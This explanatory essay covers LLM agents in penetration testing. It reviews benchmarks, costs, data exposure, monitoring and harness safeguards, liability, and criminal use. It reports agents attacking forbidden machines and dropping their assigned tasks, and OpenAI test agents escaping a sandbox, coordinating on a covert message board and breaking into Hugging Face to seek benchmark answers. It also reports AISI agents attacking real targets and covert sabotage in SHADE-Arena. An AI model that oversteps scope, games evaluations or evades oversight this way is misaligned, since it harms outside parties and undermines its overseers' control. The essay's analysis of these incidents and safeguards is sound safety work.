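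Another weakness of benchmarks is that good test cases are self-contained and repeatable, while real networks, as Happe and Cito point out, are neither. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measured part of this difference by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten exercises that Irregular built from real-world vulnerabilities. The agents did well when told where to look, but became less effective and more expensive when the task was broader and more realistic.

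GOAD is also becoming too easy to show differences between models. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, and want harder tests with fewer vulnerabilities, several layers of network and more active defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* calls for benchmarks that measure cost and how well the models fit into security teams' daily work, as well as success. A buyer would need to know the cost as well as the success rate, since three successes in five attempts can cost either $1.75 or $21.35 an hour.

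### The provider sees the client's weaknesses

Cheap access depends on providers continuing to allow it. Happe and Cito acknowledge that stricter safeguards against hacking would cancel the cost advantage. By 2026, they observed that providers were increasingly restricting their most capable models to approved users. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to 12 founding partners and 40 other vetted organisations.

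To get cheap access, the tester also has to send the client's data to the provider, including any files, account names and passwords the agent reads. If the agent finds a way in, the provider's servers hold a description of an unrepaired vulnerability. The 2026 version of Cochise can keep the target network disconnected from the internet, but the agent still sends the output of its commands to the provider. Only a few countries have companies that offer leading models, so a client in Austria would usually have its information sent abroad.

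Open-weight models can avoid this problem if the tester runs them on private hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight, but in their 2025 study Happe and Cito used it through its maker's cloud service. They ran the smaller Qwen3 on a rented machine with a single AI processor, and it failed to update its plan with its findings and often hallucinated successes.

Open-weight models have since improved. *Watching Agents Work*, a test on 54 targets by the security company ProjectDiscovery, compared four open-weight models with Anthropic models up to Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models, performed best and cost $24.09 for all 54 targets. The most expensive way of doing the work cost about a hundred times as much as the cheapest, and whether a model was open or closed did not predict where it fell in that range.

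Those bills don't show what it would cost a testing company to run such a model itself. For *Benchmarking Self Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, TrustedSec planned to test 21 models on its own equipment, with 100 runs per challenge, but after a week cut the number to six because the extra results no longer justified the computing cost. Smaller models are easier to host, and Happe and Cito expect a more structured harness to make up for some of the models' weaknesses.

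Running a model privately avoids sending the client's data to an outside provider, but the tester still depends on whoever trained the model. All four open-weight models in ProjectDiscovery's test came from Chinese companies. Happe and Cito also warn that any model, open or closed, could contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave in certain circumstances. They cite *SHADE-Arena* (2025), in which Kutasov, Sun and colleagues told models to carry out a secret task alongside their main one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 27% of cases. Because the models were instructed to do this, the experiment shows that an agent can conceal sabotage, but it isn't evidence that any released model contains a backdoor.

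## Can such systems be kept safe, and where did the authors expect them to lead?

On a client's network, an agent can lock accounts, crash servers or attack machines that belong to someone else. Happe and Cito saw some of this in their 2025 GOAD study. In their review, they report that some models attacked machines the instructions had explicitly put off limits. In another case, the agent dropped its assigned task and started on an unrelated security problem. They don't say how often either happened, so the study shows that agents can break the rules of a test but not how likely they are to.

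### Why an instruction is a weak limit

In the GOAD study, the prompt listed the addresses the agent could attack and those it had to leave alone. Such instructions influence what a model writes, but so does the rest of the prompt, including a goal that may be easier to reach by attacking a forbidden address. The instructions also can't stop a command once the model has written it. A firewall blocks traffic to forbidden addresses whatever the model writes.

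An outsider can also give an agent instructions by planting them in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Penetration-testing agents are especially exposed because their job is to read files and replies from machines that other people control. Happe and Cito call such agents high-value targets because they combine access to private data with powerful tools and a connection to the outside. Whoever hijacked one could turn it against its owner or an unrelated company, and the victim might then blame the tester.

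### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

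The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit software to obtain a secret string. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also cut the test machines off from the internet, except for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in that service, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

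In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. An internal research model had done most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board to share what they found. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the secret string by cheating, but they kept going because the benchmark's public documentation suggested that the grader also checked how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

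Some agents recognised the limits in their written reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Prompt injection relies on the same readiness to accept a stranger's text as permission, although nobody had planted this message to hijack the agent. Other agents refused to take part.

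The UK's AISI had a similar problem in late July. It had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained activity against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which counts 19 cases in 122 attempts, all unsuccessful and with no known harm. OpenAI (2026) says two of the 19 involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

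AISI's prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to avoid, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. In passages quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI says that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but that it had not foreseen the need for them. Written rules generally have this problem, because they cover only what their author has thought of.

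Instructions can also be wrong. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise. Anthropic found three incidents with the same kind of error when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and later added a fourth, from January 2026.

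The first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, far below AISI's 19 cases in 122 attempts. Neither figure is a failure rate for commercial testing, because the tasks and internet access differed. The companies had also weakened or removed safeguards that customers normally have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (the model's standing instructions) cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Instructions can therefore help a lot, at least when combined with a suitable harness. But a penetration tester needs a model willing to attack, so a commercial test may resemble these evaluations more than ordinary ChatGPT use does.

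Newer models aren't necessarily better at staying within limits. In September, AISI (2026) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on.

### Safeguards for an agent that has to attack

Happe and Cito list several existing safeguards, most of them designed for agents in general, and some don't suit penetration testing well. Input filters check for criminal requests or planted instructions, and code scanners check for malicious programs. But a penetration tester's requests and programs are expected to look malicious, so a filter strict enough to stop criminals would also block legitimate work.

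Another safeguard, Google's CaMeL, separates data from instructions, so the agent can use outside text as information without letting it change which actions the system takes. This is a promising defence against prompt injection, but penetration testers have to change plans based on what they find. An agent that finds an unexpected web server, for example, should be able to start testing it. Developers would have to decide in advance which discoveries may change the plan.

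Checks on an agent's goals are a better fit. A second system compares the agent's reasoning with the user's stated aim and raises an alarm when they diverge, which could catch the kind of task-switching Happe and Cito saw. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using findings from the investigation. The method also works only as long as a model's written reasoning shows what it is about to do.

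Happe and Cito consider human oversight essential in production, but the number of decisions makes it difficult. The GOAD agent with o1 and GPT-4o issued about 200 commands in a run of up to two hours, or roughly one every 35 seconds. A person who checked them all would save little time by using the agent. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responding to alerts takes much less attention than checking every command, but some damage may occur before anyone intervenes.

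The harness can enforce limits more reliably. The 2026 version that Happe and Cito describe in *Cochise* runs the agent on a separate computer, from which it sends commands to a machine inside the test network. The agent therefore can't alter its own program, settings or logs. Every command passes through the harness, which can also hold it until a person or another LLM approves it. Even a simple check of each command's destination could have stopped many of the attacks on forbidden machines in 2025.

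The agent can still do harm. It can run any command on the machine inside the network, and a permitted command can crash a permitted server. Incalmo's five broad tasks give the model much less freedom, and this design, which made Incalmo more reliable, probably makes it safer too. Keeping the target network offline protects outsiders, but a client's working network usually needs the internet, and agents need it to install tools. OpenAI left a route open for installing tools, and AISI allowed full internet access. In both cases, agents used the connection to go beyond the test.

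### Telling testers from criminals

Happe and Cito think the central problem is that ethical and criminal hackers use the same techniques. Better filters can't solve this. Whether the target knows about the attack doesn't distinguish them either, since a red-team exercise is supposed to surprise the defenders. They conclude that the only difference is the effect on the target, which comes too late for filtering.

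Penetration testers also differ from attackers in having permission, which they get before they start. A provider can't detect that permission by filtering commands, but it can ask who the user is and what the client has authorised. This is the best argument for vetted access, which reserves the strongest or least restricted models for approved users.

Happe and Cito warned in 2025 that safety should not become an excuse for putting ethical hacking prototypes in "walled gardens", closed platforms whose owners can later charge for access. Their warning was about testing prototypes, but it also applies to the models themselves. They hope LLMs will make security testing affordable for small businesses and charities, which are unlikely to be among the first users a provider approves.

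Hugging Face's staff, who lacked approval, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. The attacking models, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards inside OpenAI. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures, and advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an emergency. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme.

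The case for restricting the strongest models has grown stronger since the paper appeared. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's later tests, which suggests that it still had limits, but few people would want to give such a model to anonymous users.

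By 2026, Happe and Cito described restricted access as a way for providers to prevent abuse, and did not repeat their warning. They published Cochise openly, arguing that its offensive ability comes from the models and that criminals usually prefer ready-made tools. Vetting gives defenders a head start, but OpenAI expects open-weight models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its own models. The head start is useful only if small organisations also get approval before then.

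### Who is liable?

Happe and Cito ask who would be liable if an agent ran a destructive command unrelated to its task and disrupted a company, or even a power plant. It could be the tester, the client, the developer of the harness or the provider of the model, but they don't answer the question. The one precedent they cite made a company liable for its own chatbot's advice, so it is of limited help when an agent supplied by one company and operated by another damages a third.

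The incidents of 2026 make responsibility harder to assign. OpenAI says that no human directed its agents' dangerous actions. In the AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, so both developers' models were involved. Detailed logs like those Cochise keeps can help establish what happened, but not who should have prevented it.

New law may not settle this soon. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face attack. It would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the bill's duty to report serious incidents applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". An attack that began in an evaluation might therefore not have to be reported, even if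 it harmed an outside company.

### From faster criminals to automated campaigns

Happe and Cito expected criminals, like testers, to move from interactive use of LLMs to autonomous hacking. In mid-2025, abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed attackers using LLMs to speed up familiar work, such as looking up information, writing and debugging malware, and drafting phishing messages. The attackers did not invent new methods of attack. The closest case to an autonomous operation was a political influence service in which an LLM helped decide the actions of about 100 fake social media accounts. OpenAI had also reported that attackers were beginning to explore LLM-driven penetration testing.

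Attackers went further within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

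The November campaign relied mainly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, so Happe and Cito's finding about familiar methods still held, but people had to do less of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, which suggests that poor reliability was slowing criminals as well as testers. The Hugging Face attack, which was not a criminal campaign, involved previously unknown vulnerabilities and no human direction. It showed that the limits seen in the 2025 reports no longer applied to the strongest models.

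### The transition Happe expects

Three months before that attack, Happe had revisited the outlook in a post for netidee, *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). On whether LLMs can hack enterprise networks, he wrote, "They can." He based this on Cochise's newer results and on Claude Mythos Preview, whose successes had come on practice networks and in vulnerability research. The Hugging Face attack later provided the missing example from a company's production systems.

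Happe is cautiously optimistic about the long run, because better testing should make everyone more secure, but he expects an uncomfortable period first, in which attackers improve faster than defenders can respond. Defenders have to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and defensive work demands a reliability that LLMs still lack. Attacks can also be much cheaper than defense. In a study of LLM-powered attacks on systems that use LLMs to repair software, Happe and his colleagues found that the attacker spent one dollar for every $100,000 the defender spent. That ratio comes from one unusual kind of target, so it is weak evidence about the cost of defending an ordinary network.

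Hugging Face's response to an intrusion offers some support for Happe's long-term optimism. An LLM-based system helped detect the intrusion, and LLM agents reconstructed it in hours rather than the days Hugging Face would have expected. Happe's advice to other defenders is mostly conventional, such as installing updates, restricting access, keeping logs and dividing networks into separate parts. He notes AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could exploit only poorly protected systems, and adds that most systems are poorly protected.

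Happe is less sure what will happen to testers. Many assignments consist of working through a checklist, finding the obvious weaknesses and writing a report, and agents can increasingly do this at lower cost. He thinks the jobs of people who test unusual systems and question unstated assumptions are safer for now. But junior testers learn by doing the routine work, and he doesn't know where future senior testers will come from if agents take it over. He presents this as a concern and cites no employment figures.

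Happe and Cito had raised a related problem in 2025. They hoped LLMs would help less experienced workers, but observed that autonomous agents need highly skilled supervisors. They worried that students who relied on LLMs too early would not develop the necessary skills, and cited a study that linked using an AI assistant to weaker learning. The study's participants were writing essays, so it is weak evidence about security training, but the concern about supervision doesn't depend on it. If production systems need expert supervisors, automating the work that trains those experts will eventually make the systems harder to supervise.

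Happe therefore prefers LLMs that assist testers to LLMs that replace them. A tester could, for example, debate ideas with one or get help with a tool last used two years ago, and would learn something by doing so. He does not explain why a testing company would keep paying juniors for work that an agent can do more cheaply.
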